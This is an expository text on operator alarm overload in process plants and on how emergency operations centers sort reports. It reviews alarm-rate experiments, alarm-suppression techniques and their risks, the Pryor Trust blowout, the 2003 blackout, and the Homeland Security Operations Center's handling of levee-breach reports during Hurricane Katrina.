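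The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation suppliers, commissioned Louisiana State University to test whether the published targets were right by running experiments that varied the alarm rate. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) reports the first experiment, in which 39 volunteers each worked through ten scenarios on a pipeline simulator. Half of the scenarios listed alarms in order of time and half grouped them by priority. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by the consortium's David Strobhar and Louisiana State's Craig Harvey, adds that the volunteers were students and that the rates were 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes.

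The students responded equally fast at every rate up to 10. At 20 they responded significantly more slowly, and Uhack describes the drop in performance between 10 and 20 as severe. Grouping the alarms by priority reduced this drop. Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015) recommended a limit of one alarm a minute and a display that groups alarms by priority.

That limit is the highest rate the students handled without slowing down. The experiment included no rates between 10 and 20, so the slowdown could have started anywhere between them. The students also worked at each rate for only ten minutes, and a third of their alarms were high priority, a far larger share than a well-run plant would produce.

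The second experiment used professionals and much longer sessions. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) describes six one-hour scenarios with 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms every ten minutes. Chemical Processing reports that refinery operators and pipeline controllers took part, and that 80% of the alarms were low priority. Participants averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. A queue began to form only at the highest rate. Participants maintained their speed on high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the rest. The operators at Milford Haven, where 87% of alarms ranked as high priority, could not have saved much time that way.

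These results fit the backlog rule, but they also show that a center will overestimate what its crew can handle on a busy day if it measures *h* on a quiet one. If an alarm occupies an operator for 26 seconds, *h* is about 2.3 alarms a minute. Thirty alarms in ten minutes is three a minute, so the queue should grow by 0.7 a minute and reach about 40 in an hour. But at the lowest alarm rate *h* was about 3.2, which would have suggested that the operators could keep up with three a minute. They slowed down at higher rates because they had to spend more time assessing new alarms.

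The professionals also repeated part of the students' experiment. The two groups performed about the same at 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but the professionals were roughly twice as fast at 20. An exercise at a comfortable pace will therefore not show which crew members can cope with a flood.

Strobhar and Harvey concluded that the published targets are conservative. With the same 80% allowance, their 19 to 26 seconds per alarm gives a limit of about 18 to 25 alarms in ten minutes, roughly twice the standard. But their operators had almost nothing to do except answer alarms. In a real upset, operators also adjust the process, watch trends and talk on the phone, which may be why the filmed operators needed about twice as long for each alarm. Strobhar and Harvey accept this, and argue that anyone who publishes a target should state how much other work it assumes.

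Ten alarms in ten minutes is therefore a sensible design limit, with some margin for trained people, and there is no good evidence that performance collapses at the eleventh alarm. Whether an operator needs 19 or 49 seconds per alarm makes little difference at Milford Haven. Each operator would have been about 100 alarms behind when the cloud exploded at the faster rate, and about 120 behind at the slower one.

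### What a count misses

Counting alarms gives each one the same weight, although some take far longer to handle than others. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, compares a high level in a tank with a pump that has stopped when it should be running. The operator can restart the pump or start the spare, and could handle several such alarms in ten minutes. The high tank level may take so much diagnosis that a few alarms like it would fill an hour. According to the magazine, an operator might manage ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if all of them are simple.

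Companies in the consortium that Reising and Montgomery studied complained that the EEMUA targets don't account for a plant's size or automation. The same limit applies to an operator with a small, highly automated unit and to one who must make most adjustments to a large unit by hand. When Reising and Montgomery compared average alarm rates with more than 30 other characteristics of the consoles, they found hardly any strong correlations, so they had no simple way to adjust the target for the kind of plant.

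Counts can also exaggerate the load when several alarms have the same cause. If each failed pump raises one alarm for the failure, another for low flow and a third for low pressure, a count of 15 may represent only five problems. Fifteen unrelated alarms are much harder to handle, because each needs its own diagnosis. Repeated calls about one flooded bridge inflate an emergency operations center's count in the same way. A center can correct for this by counting events as well as signals, but it can do so reliably only when it reviews the shift afterwards and knows which signals had the same cause.

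An unforeseen emergency, by contrast, can reduce the number of signals a crew can handle, since even a few could occupy everyone. Neither study tested this. The volunteers at Louisiana State responded to planned scenarios on a simulator, and the filmed operators were training for upsets that someone had foreseen. For the same reason, handling times from routine work are a poor guide to the first hours of a new kind of crisis. Security analysts regularly face this difficulty because they often have no earlier case to go by.

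Finally, a crew can go wrong at any alarm rate. The magazine Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) lists three such failures: concentrating so hard on one problem that alarms from another go unheeded, trusting a wrongly assigned priority, and interpreting alarms through a mistaken idea of what the plant is doing. The crew at Three Mile Island made the third mistake when they took the pressurizer level to mean that the reactor had too much water. Counting their alarms would have shown the flood but not this mistaken belief. A supervisor could have found it by asking them what they thought was wrong and which readings didn't fit.

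## Cutting alarms before they reach the operator

A plant with too many alarms can add operators or send its existing operators fewer alarms. To send fewer, a team first reviews every configured alarm and removes those that were never needed, a process called rationalization. Engineers then write rules that withhold or combine the remaining alarms when they would give the operator no new information. The review comes first because engineers can't safely hide an alarm without knowing what it is for.

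### No response, no alarm

The team reviews the alarms one at a time and asks what the operator should do when each one sounds. If the answer is nothing, the team either logs the signal without sounding an alarm or removes it entirely. For each alarm it keeps, the team records the likely cause, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do, and how long the operator has to do it. For example, a storage tank's high-level alarm might sound because an inlet valve is stuck open, in which case the tank will overflow unless the operator closes a second valve upstream.

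The alarm threshold determines how long the operator has to respond. If the tank overflows at 100% and the level rises by one percentage point a minute, an alarm at 80% leaves the operator 20 minutes. An alarm at 95% leaves five minutes, half the 10 minutes the IChemE Safety Centre allows for an average alarm. The team would then have to lower the threshold or let the control system close the valve.

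The consequence and the time limit together determine an alarm's priority. An overflow of flammable liquid in five minutes outranks a slow loss of product over a whole shift. The usual target is for about 80% of the alarms that sound to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. An operator facing 40 alarms would then have about two to deal with first, compared with about 35 if the share of high-priority alarms were the same as at Milford Haven. In the Louisiana State University experiment, grouping alarms by priority improved students' performance by about 40% at 20 alarms in ten minutes, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*.

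The 80/15/5 split is a check on the ranking. A team that treats it as a quota can meet it by demoting alarms that deserve attention. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, too many high-priority alarms mean that either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone assigned the priorities wrongly. If the plant is unsafe, demoting alarms would not make it safer.

Reviewing every alarm takes experts from several disciplines a long time, so many plants start with the "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most often. *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue*, an article from Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, reports that the ten most frequent alarms account for nearly 39% of the alarm load on average. On one large cruise ship, work on the top ten cut the number of alarms by 21% in the first week, equivalent to 101,925 fewer alarms over six months. The ship had therefore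 been producing about 2,700 alarms a day.

The IChemE Safety Centre advises a full review instead of this shortcut if the priority shares are far from the target, because changing priorities one alarm at a time can make matters worse. Counting frequent alarms is also little help with floods, because an alarm that stays silent for years and then sounds with a hundred others during a shutdown won't appear in the top ten. A team can find such alarms by checking the log of a past upset for those that would still have sounded with its proposed changes in place.

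### Rules for withholding an alarm

An alarm that is generally useful can still be useless at a particular moment. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, a report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, catalogued the kinds of rules for handling such alarms. Some remove nuisance alarms, and others remove alarms that repeat what the operator already knows. Most are simple enough to explain using a tank or a pump as an example.

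A deadband, the gap between the levels at which an alarm starts and clears, stops the alarm from chattering, but it can be too wide. A high-level alarm that starts at 80% and clears only at 70% stays lit long after the level has returned to normal, and the operator gets no second warning if the level climbs again from 75%.

A delay timer holds an alarm until its condition has lasted for a set time. If the flow in a pipe dips for three seconds whenever operators switch pumps, a five-second delay prevents that alarm. The same delay makes almost no difference for a tank whose level rises by one point a minute, but it could be far too long for a compressor that can wreck itself in seconds.

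Shelving lets the operator hide an alarm temporarily. Suppose a faulty sensor keeps reporting a hot bearing, and a technician has already confirmed that the bearing is cool. The operator shelves the alarm for four hours, after which it returns automatically. Without the time limit, shelving would switch the alarm off, and the next shift might never learn that the bearing had no alarm. The outgoing and incoming operators should therefore go through the shelved list together at handover.

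Several alarms often have one cause, and a rule can show the alarm for the cause while hiding the alarms for its effects. When a pump stops, the flow behind it is bound to drop, so the system can show "pump stopped" and hide "low flow". A similar rule works for measurements with two thresholds: once a tank has passed its very high limit, the operator no longer needs the alarm for the high one. Some systems highlight whichever alarm came first, but that alarm isn't always the cause, because a slow sensor may report the original fault after a fast one has reported its effect.

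Suppression by plant state withholds alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current operating mode. For example, low pressure is a warning sign in a running boiler but normal in a cold one. If a plant uses one fixed set of thresholds, its worst alarm floods occur during shutdowns, when hundreds of readings leave their running range as intended.

Engineers must also decide what to do with a withheld alarm. A system can discard it, keep it on a list that operators can open, or show it on a second screen for less important alarms. Operators may need a discarded alarm later to confirm a diagnosis. A second screen keeps every alarm visible but can distract them.

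Overview displays make the remaining alarms easier to read. The oldest kind is a panel of tiles, each with a fixed place and meaning, so an experienced operator can recognize an alarm by its position without reading it. A scrolling list holds more detail, including the order in which alarms arrived, but is hard to use when alarms arrive quickly. In tests by O'Hara and colleagues, operators disliked scrolling and mostly stopped doing it when they were busy. One operator who had thought tiles old-fashioned preferred them by the end. Eight of the twelve operators ranked a small set of tiles for key alarms combined with a list for details as their first choice.

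Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a trial in which the operator's strategy for responding to alarms affected how well a particular display worked. A center that changes its screens should therefore expect to retrain its staff.

Software can also try to recognize a whole flood. The catalog from 2000 already included rules that match a pattern of alarms to its usual cause. A machine-learning version learns patterns from records of earlier floods, compares the first alarms of a new flood with them, and displays the closest match. This could help operators diagnose a fault faster if it has happened before. A new kind of fault may match nothing, or it may resemble a familiar one and lead the software to suggest the wrong cause.

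### Thirty alarms from one pump

Suppose a pump that supplies cooling water to a reactor and a compressor stops without warning. The reactor starts to heat up, the compressor shuts itself down, and thirty alarms sound within two minutes. In this invented example, the techniques reduce them to two:

| What the engineers change | Alarms removed | Alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization sends status messages such as "valve closed" to the log | 6 | 24 |
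| A deadband and a short delay stop a fluctuating flow reading from repeating its alarm | 5 | 19 |
| Where a low and a very low limit have both tripped, only the more serious alarm shows | 3 | 16 |
| Effects of the stopped pump, such as low flow and the compressor's shutdown, fold into the pump alarm | 9 | 7 |
| Readings that are normal for a stopped compressor no longer raise alarms | 5 | 2 |

The remaining alarms are "cooling pump stopped" and "reactor temperature high". Both stay because the operator responds to them differently. The operator starts the spare pump when the cooling pump stops, and cuts the feed to the reactor when its temperature is high.

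The operators whom Reising, Downs and Bayn filmed took an average of 49 seconds per alarm. At that rate, thirty alarms would take about 25 minutes and two would take less than two minutes. The real saving would be smaller, since an experienced operator would recognize many of the thirty as the same problem. But the operator would still have to find the reactor temperature among the thirty lines first.

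In the same example, a sensible rule can also hide an alarm the operator needs. Suppose the pump stopped because a pipe had burst. The operator starts the spare, but no water reaches the reactor. The "low flow" alarm was redundant while both pumps were stopped, but now it is the best evidence of the burst pipe, so the rule has to release it as soon as a pump is running. If the rule hid the alarm for a fixed half hour instead, the operator would see a healthy pump and an overheating reactor, with nothing to explain why the reactor was overheating.

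### What simulators have shown

Alarm reduction clearly makes an operator's work more pleasant. The evidence that it leads to better decisions is more mixed.

O'Hara and colleagues tested twelve professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland on a full simulator at Halden, Norway. Working in pairs, the operators faced sixteen scenarios, half simple and half complex, ranging from a routine turbine trip to a snowstorm that disabled the main transformer. The researchers varied the display and the number of alarms. Crews saw either every alarm, about half of them after nuisance alarms were removed, or about a quarter after redundant ones were removed as well. The researchers compared the plant's behavior with the best possible course, recorded which necessary steps each crew completed, and stopped the simulator to ask the operators what was happening and how hard they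 were working.

Every crew detected and handled every fault, whichever alarm system it used. The alarm systems made no significant difference to how well the plant performed. They had a few modest effects on the operators' actions and workload, most of which depended on how complex the scenario was. The researchers had even accepted a 10% risk of a false positive on each test, instead of the usual 5%.

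Ten of the twelve operators nevertheless preferred the greatest reduction, and all twelve ranked no reduction last. They said important alarms were easier to find among fewer others, and they did not identify any important information that the rules had removed.

O'Hara and colleagues believe the effects really were small because even the worst of their alarm systems was well designed, the simulator offered plenty of other information, and the operators adapted how they worked to whatever they had. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't have found much benefit anyway. If every crew succeeds without alarm reduction, reduction can't turn a failure into a success, and with only six crews a moderate improvement could easily go undetected. The results provide little evidence about a badly designed panel like the one at Three Mile Island.

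Earlier experiments reviewed in the same report also had inconsistent results. Baker and colleagues (1985) tested seven crews of two, who detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late. A filter that removed about half of the alarms made little difference. Fujita (1988, 1989) tested a system that ranked alarms according to the situation. Nine crews identified the first fault no faster with it, but they noticed a second fault sooner in three out of four scenarios. In a study by Fink and colleagues (1992), operators missed half as many unusual alarms when the display withheld the alarms that normally accompany a reactor shutdown. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helped him understand the event.

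Fujita's and Fink's results suggest that alarm reduction may help most when a second problem arises while everyone is working on the first. A flood does the most damage then, because the operators already have an explanation for every alarm. Baker's results conflict with theirs, though, and the experiments are hard to compare because their displays differed.

A newer study, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022), tested a much larger reduction by putting eleven qualified operators through simulated emergencies at an ethylene plant. A refrigeration compressor stopped, and the operator had to isolate the plant. This normally produced about 250 alarms, but only about five when the alarms adapted to the state of the plant. In some scenarios, automation also took over routine work, reducing the operator's control moves from about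 120 to eight. During each emergency, one valve stayed open although the screen showed it as closed, much like the false indications at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven. The team also described the work in a trade article, Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021).

Operators reported a substantially lower workload with five alarms than with 250, but the plant flared (burned off) about the same amount of gas, which was the study's measure of performance. The automation reduced both workload and flaring. According to the journal abstract, alarm design and automation both affected workload and performance, but the only effect of the adaptive alarms in its list of findings is a lower workload. The trade article's headline claim of 35% to 70% reductions in response time, workload and flaring is for the alarms and automation combined, so it doesn't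 show the effect of the alarms alone.

The researchers measured the gas burned between the first alarm and the moment the operator found the faulty valve. Similar totals suggest that removing 98% of the alarms did little to help operators find the valve sooner, possibly because the screen still showed the wrong valve position. The operators also knew in advance that a valve would fail and were presumably looking for it. In a real emergency they would have had no such warning, and removing alarms might have helped more.

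Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared four kinds of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, were split into groups of 23. One group had an unrationalized alarm system, and another had one that filtered out non-critical alarms. Error rates were about the same in the two scenarios without an alarm flood. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field crew made the repair. The group with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors and kept the plant running longer, although their settings were further from those in the written procedure.

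About the same number of alarms tripped in both groups during the flood, so the benefit probably came from what the participants saw on their screens. This is the clearest experimental support for rationalization, but the evidence is only moderate. The researchers made about thirty comparisons between the two groups, enough to produce one or two significant results by chance, and the participants were students, who may need more help than experienced operators.

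Another group in the same experiment had an AI support system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to recover. In the quieter scenarios, they responded faster and performed better than a group with the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI support. In the alarm flood, they acknowledged more alarms, but their error rate was not significantly different. Amazu and colleagues also trained statistical models to predict from the control system's logs whether an operator would fail. A supervisor could use such a model to see when someone needs help, which may be more practical than asking an overloaded operator to report it.

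### When too little gets through

These experiments all tested whether fewer alarms would help. Two real failures illustrate what happens when an important alarm is missing, which none of the experiments tested.

On 22 January 2018, a gas well called Pryor Trust blew out and caught fire near Quinton, Oklahoma, killing five workers. Drillers fill a well with a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight keeps gas in the surrounding rock. If gas gets in anyway, it pushes mud out at the top, so the crew watches for more mud coming out than expected. At Pryor Trust, gas entered while crews were pulling out the drill pipe, and they didn't recognize the signs in time to close the well.

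Before a gas well blowout, the day driller and the night driller had both turned off the rig's entire alarm system. The US Chemical Safety Board (2019), in *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9*, found that this contributed to both of them missing warning signs that the system had alarms for. The system did not adjust well to different kinds of work, such as drilling and pulling pipe. The Board concluded that if the system had been on, it would probably have produced too many nuisance alarms, which could lead drillers to switch it off.

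Suppressing alarms by plant state would have fixed that problem. Pulling pipe changes the amount of mud in the well, so limits chosen for drilling will cause false alarms. Engineers could have set different limits for each operation and kept the alarm for unexpected gains in mud active throughout. Without that option, the drillers had to either put up with false alarms or silence them. However, the alarms were only one of several causes. The Board also faulted the planning of the operation and found that crews had skipped checks that could have revealed the gas, so a working alarm might not have saved them.

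At Pryor Trust people switched the alarms off, but in the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 the alarms failed and nobody at the utility knew. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, which supplied power in northern Ohio, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. without any alert that it had failed. According to the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the program stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it until its storage overflowed.

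The operators took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched trees and shut down. Other organizations phoned about signs of trouble, but the operators discounted some of these reports because their own system showed nothing wrong. Computer staff restarted servers that had also failed, without checking with the operators that the alarms were working again. When the operators realized at about 3:42 that their system had failed, they had little time left to act. The failures began to spread rapidly soon after four o'clock, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

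A working alarm system would have given the operators a chance to reduce the load on the remaining lines. The Task Force also blamed poor tree trimming and weak monitoring by the regional organizations that oversee the grid. But the software failure changed how the operators treated other information. When alarms are silent, a phone call reporting trouble sounds like a mistake, unless the operators know that the alarms have failed and that the call is their best information.

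### Telling safe suppression from dangerous suppression

An engineer can check a suppression rule before using it by asking five questions:

1. Does the hidden alarm call for any action that the visible alarms don't?
2. Does the rule depend on a measurement of the plant's actual state, or only on what the control system ordered?
3. Does the alarm return automatically when the reason for hiding it ends?
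4. Can operators see that alarms are hidden, and open the list in one step?
5. If the alarm software stops working, will an independent system tell someone?

The rule in the pump example is safe if "low flow" requires no action except starting the spare pump, a sensor confirms that the pump has stopped, and the system re-enables the alarm once a pump is running. Switching off every alarm on a drilling rig hides ones that call for urgent action, and nothing re-enables them. FirstEnergy lacked the fifth kind of protection, which can be as simple as sending a test signal through the whole alarm system every minute to a separate device that sounds its own alarm if the signal doesn't arrive.

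Suppression rules should never rely on a sensor or signal that the hidden alarm might show to be wrong. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a closed outlet valve as open. A rule that suppressed a vessel's high-level alarm whenever its outlet valve was shown as open would have hidden the alarm that could have alerted operators to the false reading.

Even a rule that passes all five questions covers only situations that its designers thought of. Several operators in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study worried that the strongest rules might remove something important, and one wanted the maximum reduction only if the logic was 100% correct. The operators also opposed letting each person choose how many alarms to hide, because a colleague who didn't know the setting could misread a quiet screen. Nearly all of them preferred to have hidden alarms on a list they could open, rather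 than on a second screen that was always visible. They thought the second screen might distract them or lead someone to read the wrong list.

A busy operator will seldom open the list of hidden alarms, and an alarm on a list that nobody opens is little better than a discarded one. When the visible alarms don't explain what is happening, a supervisor or second operator should check the hidden ones for anything that doesn't fit the crew's diagnosis. Security operations centers need the same precaution for the blanket suppression rules their analysts write to get through a shift, and each rule should have an expiry date so that an attacker can't rely on it for long.

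## Sorting and checking reports in an emergency operations center

Suppression rules work for alarms because engineers know in advance what each alarm means, but staff in an emergency operations center have to filter reports by judgment. They do this in several steps, and a report can be delayed or lost at any of them.

### The path of a report

At intake, someone records what happened, where, who sent the report, and whether the sender saw the event or only heard about it. The record needs both the time the sender saw the event and the time the center received the report. A message that arrives at 3:00 about water seen at a bridge at 1:00 may describe a bridge that has since collapsed. The center can wait for reports, which leaves field crews free to work, or assign staff to seek them out. Seeking reports interrupts people, but it may be the only way to hear from a district whose phones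 have failed, and a center that only waits can easily mistake that district's silence for a sign that nothing is wrong.

Staff then merge duplicate reports into a single entry, with each source attached. This is safer than deleting the duplicates, because repeated calls can make a report more credible. The entry should show how many people saw the event themselves, because five agencies may all be repeating one phone call. Merging early saves work at every later step, but a wrong merge is harder to spot than a duplicate, so an analyst who is unsure can link two entries without combining them.

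Staff should sort reports by urgency before checking them, because checking takes the longest and someone has to decide what to check first. Ranking reports by how much harm they would mean if true and how much time is left to prevent it, rather than by how believable they are, puts a doubtful report of a failing dam ahead of a plausible report of a blocked side street. It also means that staff spend some of their time on frightening rumors.

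The hardest choice is whether to check a report before passing it on or to pass it on at once, marked as unconfirmed. Checking first protects officials from false reports, which could make them send boats to the wrong place or stop trusting the center. Passing it on at once gives them time to prepare. But people tend to drop the word "unconfirmed" when they repeat a report by phone, and officials who receive every rumor will soon be as overloaded as the analysts.

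A rough calculation can help officials decide whether to act on a report before it is confirmed. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *L* the harm that waiting would cause if it is true, and *C* the harm that acting would cause if it is false. Acting before confirmation is better when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*). If waiting would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%, so officials should act even on a report that is probably false, as long as its probability of being true is above 9%. Nobody can measure these quantities in a crisis, but the calculation shows why some actions need more checking than others. Evacuating a hospital can kill patients, so it needs much stronger evidence than putting a boat crew on standby, which does little harm if the report is false.

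The report then goes into a shared log or onto a shared map. A map quickly shows that four calls came from the same street, but doubtful and certain reports look alike unless the map distinguishes them. A log preserves the order of events, though few people have time to read it from the top. Each entry on the map or in the log should show its status and when it was last checked. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* that presenting people with large amounts of raw data without helping them interpret it may add to their load. They give no measurements and are writing about commanders at the scene, but a map with 400 unexplained pins could well have the same effect in a center.

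Finally, the center summarizes what it knows in a situation report. Releasing the report at fixed times gives everyone the same version and staff a chance to check it. Continuous updates are more current, but two officials who look ten minutes apart may see different versions, and neither may notice what has changed. Missouri's emergency management agency now does both. According to Esri, which sells mapping software, the agency added a live web report and kept its daily document as a record of what leaders knew when they made each decision.

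### Questions set before the crisis

An emergency operations center can't collect everything, so it should decide before a crisis which questions its officials will need answered. Emergency managers call these essential elements of information. For each question, the center should write down which decision depends on it, who will find the answer, and how often. In a city behind levees, one question would be whether any levee has broken, and if so, where and how wide the gap is. The answer determines whether the city needs boats or can wait for its pumps. To get it, the center might call the engineers responsible for the levees every hour. If nobody can reach them, the center at least knows that it can't tell whether the levees are holding.

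Staff also use the list to set priorities at the other steps. They move a report that bears on an essential question to the front of the queue, and they phone the answer to officials instead of waiting for the next situation report.

Louisiana had a list of this kind when Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. *Lack of Situational Awareness*, a chapter of the report *A Nation Still Unprepared* (US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2006), describes how the state's emergency operations center in Baton Rouge used it. Procedures required everyone involved to seek the status of set items "aggressively". Several times a day, staff compiled the answers into a situation report on topics such as casualties, shelters, hospitals, road closures and rescue missions. The report was nine pages long on the day before the storm and 75 pages long by the evening of 31 August.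 At two minutes a page, an official would have needed two and a half hours to read it.

A report organized by topic gets longer as the disaster grows, because there is more to report on every topic. A report organized around questions tied to decisions should stay shorter. For example, an official needs to know which roads ambulances can use, and the other closures can stay in the log. William Doran, who managed operations at the center, testified that his staff were "rapidly overwhelmed" by the work of separating good information from bad. They also had no plan for handling the locations of people who called 911. A representative of the state's wildlife department improvised a way to plot the calls on a map, which went to rescuers once a day. The map was valuable, but the location of someone waiting on a roof could take up to a day to reach rescuers.

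Staff who work from a fixed list can also miss something nobody expected. On Tuesday the mayor, Ray Nagin, opened the city's Convention Center as a shelter because the Superdome stadium was overcrowded, and he apparently didn't tell other officials. If a list covers only the number of people in each known shelter, it gives no one a reason to look for a crowd elsewhere. Doran learned about the crowd mainly from television. The National Guard learned about it on Wednesday, when a returning reconnaissance patrol mentioned, with the words "Oh, by the way", that about 15,000 people were there. Every request for information should therefore end with a question about what else people have seen.

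### New Orleans, 29 August 2005

The Homeland Security Operations Center (HSOC) in Washington was supposed to give the White House and the secretary of homeland security, Michael Chertoff, a reliable account of any domestic disaster. Its director, Matthew Broderick, a retired Marine general, put its size at about 300 people from some 45 agencies (*Statement of Brigadier General Matthew Broderick*, 2006). The HSOC issued situation reports at 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. Central Time, and between them it could e-mail short Spot Reports about urgent news.

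The essential question that day was whether New Orleans's levees had been breached or only overtopped. Water stops spilling over an intact levee when the storm surge falls, and pumps may be able to remove what got in, but water keeps flowing through a breach until someone closes the gap or the level in the city matches the level outside.

The Senate committee reconstructed which reports existed before the 5 p.m. situation report and what became of them. These are the most important, in Central Time:

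| Time | Report | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 a.m. | The local weather office reported a breach on the Industrial Canal | The committee found no sign that anyone at the HSOC knew of it |
| 8:25 a.m. | The mayor had said that water was coming over levees in the Ninth Ward | The HSOC passed it on in a Spot Report |
| 9:00 and 9:36 a.m. | A federal security adviser in the city reported people trapped in attics and whole districts under water | It reached the HSOC, whose leaders didn't know the adviser was there |
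| 10:22 a.m. | Water was rising in the Ninth Ward, from either a breach or overtopping | The HSOC passed it on in a second Spot Report |
| 10:41 a.m. | The Transportation Security Administration cited the weather service's report of a broken levee | It reached the HSOC, but not its leaders |
| 12:51 p.m. | The Coast Guard reported a breach and 3 to 8 feet of water in the Ninth Ward | It reached the HSOC, but not its leaders |
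| 1:14 p.m. | A federal security adviser relayed the fire department's report of a breach at the 17th Street Canal | The HSOC's leaders didn't know that advisers were sending reports |
| 4:00 p.m. | The regional weather headquarters described two breaches, one several hundred meters long | It reached the HSOC, where the military's desk forwarded it to the Pentagon at 5:25 p.m. |

The committee found no further reports from the HSOC for over six and a half hours after the second Spot Report. At 5 p.m., the HSOC reported that "preliminary reports indicate the levees in New Orleans have not been breached" and that an assessment was still pending. Chertoff received no later report that day and went to bed believing that the levees had held. The White House also received the 5 p.m. report.

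The committee could find only one statement that supported this. In an 11 a.m. video conference that an HSOC watch officer monitored, Governor Kathleen Blanco said, "I think we have not breached the levee," and added that this could change. Broderick also took comfort from television pictures of people drinking beer in the street. At the U.S. Senate hearing in February 2006, he said the pictures showed the French Quarter. Senator Joseph Lieberman pointed out that the French Quarter was on slightly higher ground and was one of the few areas that did not flood badly.

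The HSOC corrected itself that evening, but hardly anyone noticed. A Spot Report at 6:35 p.m. described breaches, failed pumps and widespread flooding. Another, at 9:30 p.m., passed on an account from Marty Bahamonde, FEMA's only official in the city, who had seen a quarter-mile breach from the air and estimated that at least two thirds of the city was under water. A third, at 10:47 p.m., estimated that flooding had affected 136,000 homes. The HSOC sent all three by e-mail, which Chertoff didn't use, and nobody phoned to make sure that senior officials had read them.

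Nearly all the department's witnesses told the Senate committee that they learned of the catastrophe on Tuesday morning. They generally considered situation reports more authoritative than Spot Reports. At 5 p.m., the HSOC had mistakenly reported finding no breaches. Broderick said that, because of this report, the 6:35 p.m. message correcting it wouldn't have excited him.

### Volume, contradiction or the rule for confirmation

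By nightfall the HSOC had nearly a dozen definite reports of levee breaches and eight that suggested them, according to *Katrina* (2006), an article in the magazine Facing South. That number was manageable, since one analyst spending ten minutes on each of 20 reports would have finished in less than three and a half hours. But staff had to find those reports among everything else that came in that day, and nobody has established how much that was.

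Broderick was probably overloaded. At the U.S. Senate hearing, he said he had 500 to 600 e-mails on his own computer, although the period over which they arrived is unclear. Reading them at one a minute would have taken between eight and ten hours. Overload could explain why he missed the Coast Guard's message, but not why nobody at the desks put it in the situation report. Lieberman asked him why nobody in the room had come to tell him that this was a catastrophe, and Broderick could not answer.

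Better planning would have made the load manageable. The HSOC drew up plans for monitoring events such as the Super Bowl but had none for Katrina. No one was responsible for gathering the levee reports in one place, though one analyst assigned only to that task could have kept up. Broderick didn't know whether anyone was following the local weather offices, although their parent agency had a desk in the HSOC.

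Broderick blamed contradictory reports. He testified that some reports described breaches while others denied them, and that nobody could tell him whether engineers could plug a gap or the pumps could keep up. His uncertainty about breaches and overtopping was reasonable in the morning, and even at 5:08 p.m. a Red Cross report suggested that some of the flooding might come from water going over the levees. But the Senate committee found only one report that the levees had held, the governor's. The others disagreed only about the scale of the disaster. The department refused to hand over the messages of individual desk officers, so the committee may not have seen every report on either side.

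The reports were also not all independent. The Transportation Security Administration was repeating the weather service, and the Coast Guard gave the same depth of 3 to 8 feet, so both reports may go back to the 8:14 a.m. warning. Several accounts of the 17th Street breach seem to come from the fire department. But by 4 p.m. the state's emergency operations center was also attributing reports of breaches to the city's water board and a National Guard barracks. So at least four organizations in or near the city had reported a breach, although it is unclear whether the HSOC received the state's report. An analyst who traced each report to its origin would have found fewer sources than reports, but would still have had good reason to believe them.

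The rule for confirming reports did more damage. Broderick wrote that the HSOC should not spread rumors, and that "we should not react to initial or unconfirmed reports" because they are almost always incomplete. The rule has a sensible purpose, since first reports are often wrong. At 5 p.m., however, the HSOC applied it only to bad news, a practice that biases a center's reports toward reassurance. It withheld several reports of breaches as unconfirmed, or overlooked them, but told the White House that the levees were apparently intact, based on no known evidence except a hedged remark from six hours earlier.

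The HSOC could have been cautious and accurate by writing, for example, "Several agencies report breaches at the Industrial and 17th Street canals. The governor said this morning that she thought the levees were holding. We have not confirmed either from the air." At 10:22 that morning, it had handled uncertainty well by reporting the rising water and saying that the cause was unknown. People were already trapped in attics, so waiting could do far more harm than a false alarm, and even a modest probability of a breach justified telling Chertoff.

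Tuesday's events are the best evidence that the demand for confirmation could cause delay by itself. Broderick told the U.S. Senate hearing that he came in at about 6 a.m., read the overnight reports and realized that the situation was grave. He then looked for "ground truth" before alerting Robert Stephan, who led the group that coordinated the federal response. Stephan learned of the breaches at about 11:30, and Broderick accepted that he should have told him sooner. The White House did not treat an eyewitness account of a breach as confirmed until the HSOC's next situation report arrived 11 hours later.

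The fixed schedule made the delay longer. FEMA's contribution was due three hours before each situation report, and FEMA set its own staff a deadline two hours before that, so its information was at least five hours old when the report came out. Broderick testified that he asked a FEMA official for more on Monday and was told to expect one report in the morning and one in the evening. FEMA's leaders also failed to forward e-mails about the breaches. But the HSOC had received a report of a broken levee by 10:41 a.m., so the deadlines and FEMA's failure to share more can't fully explain what the HSOC wrote at 5 p.m. It is also unclear how many lives better information would have saved. The Senate committee accepted that nobody may ever know how much the lack of awareness slowed the federal response.

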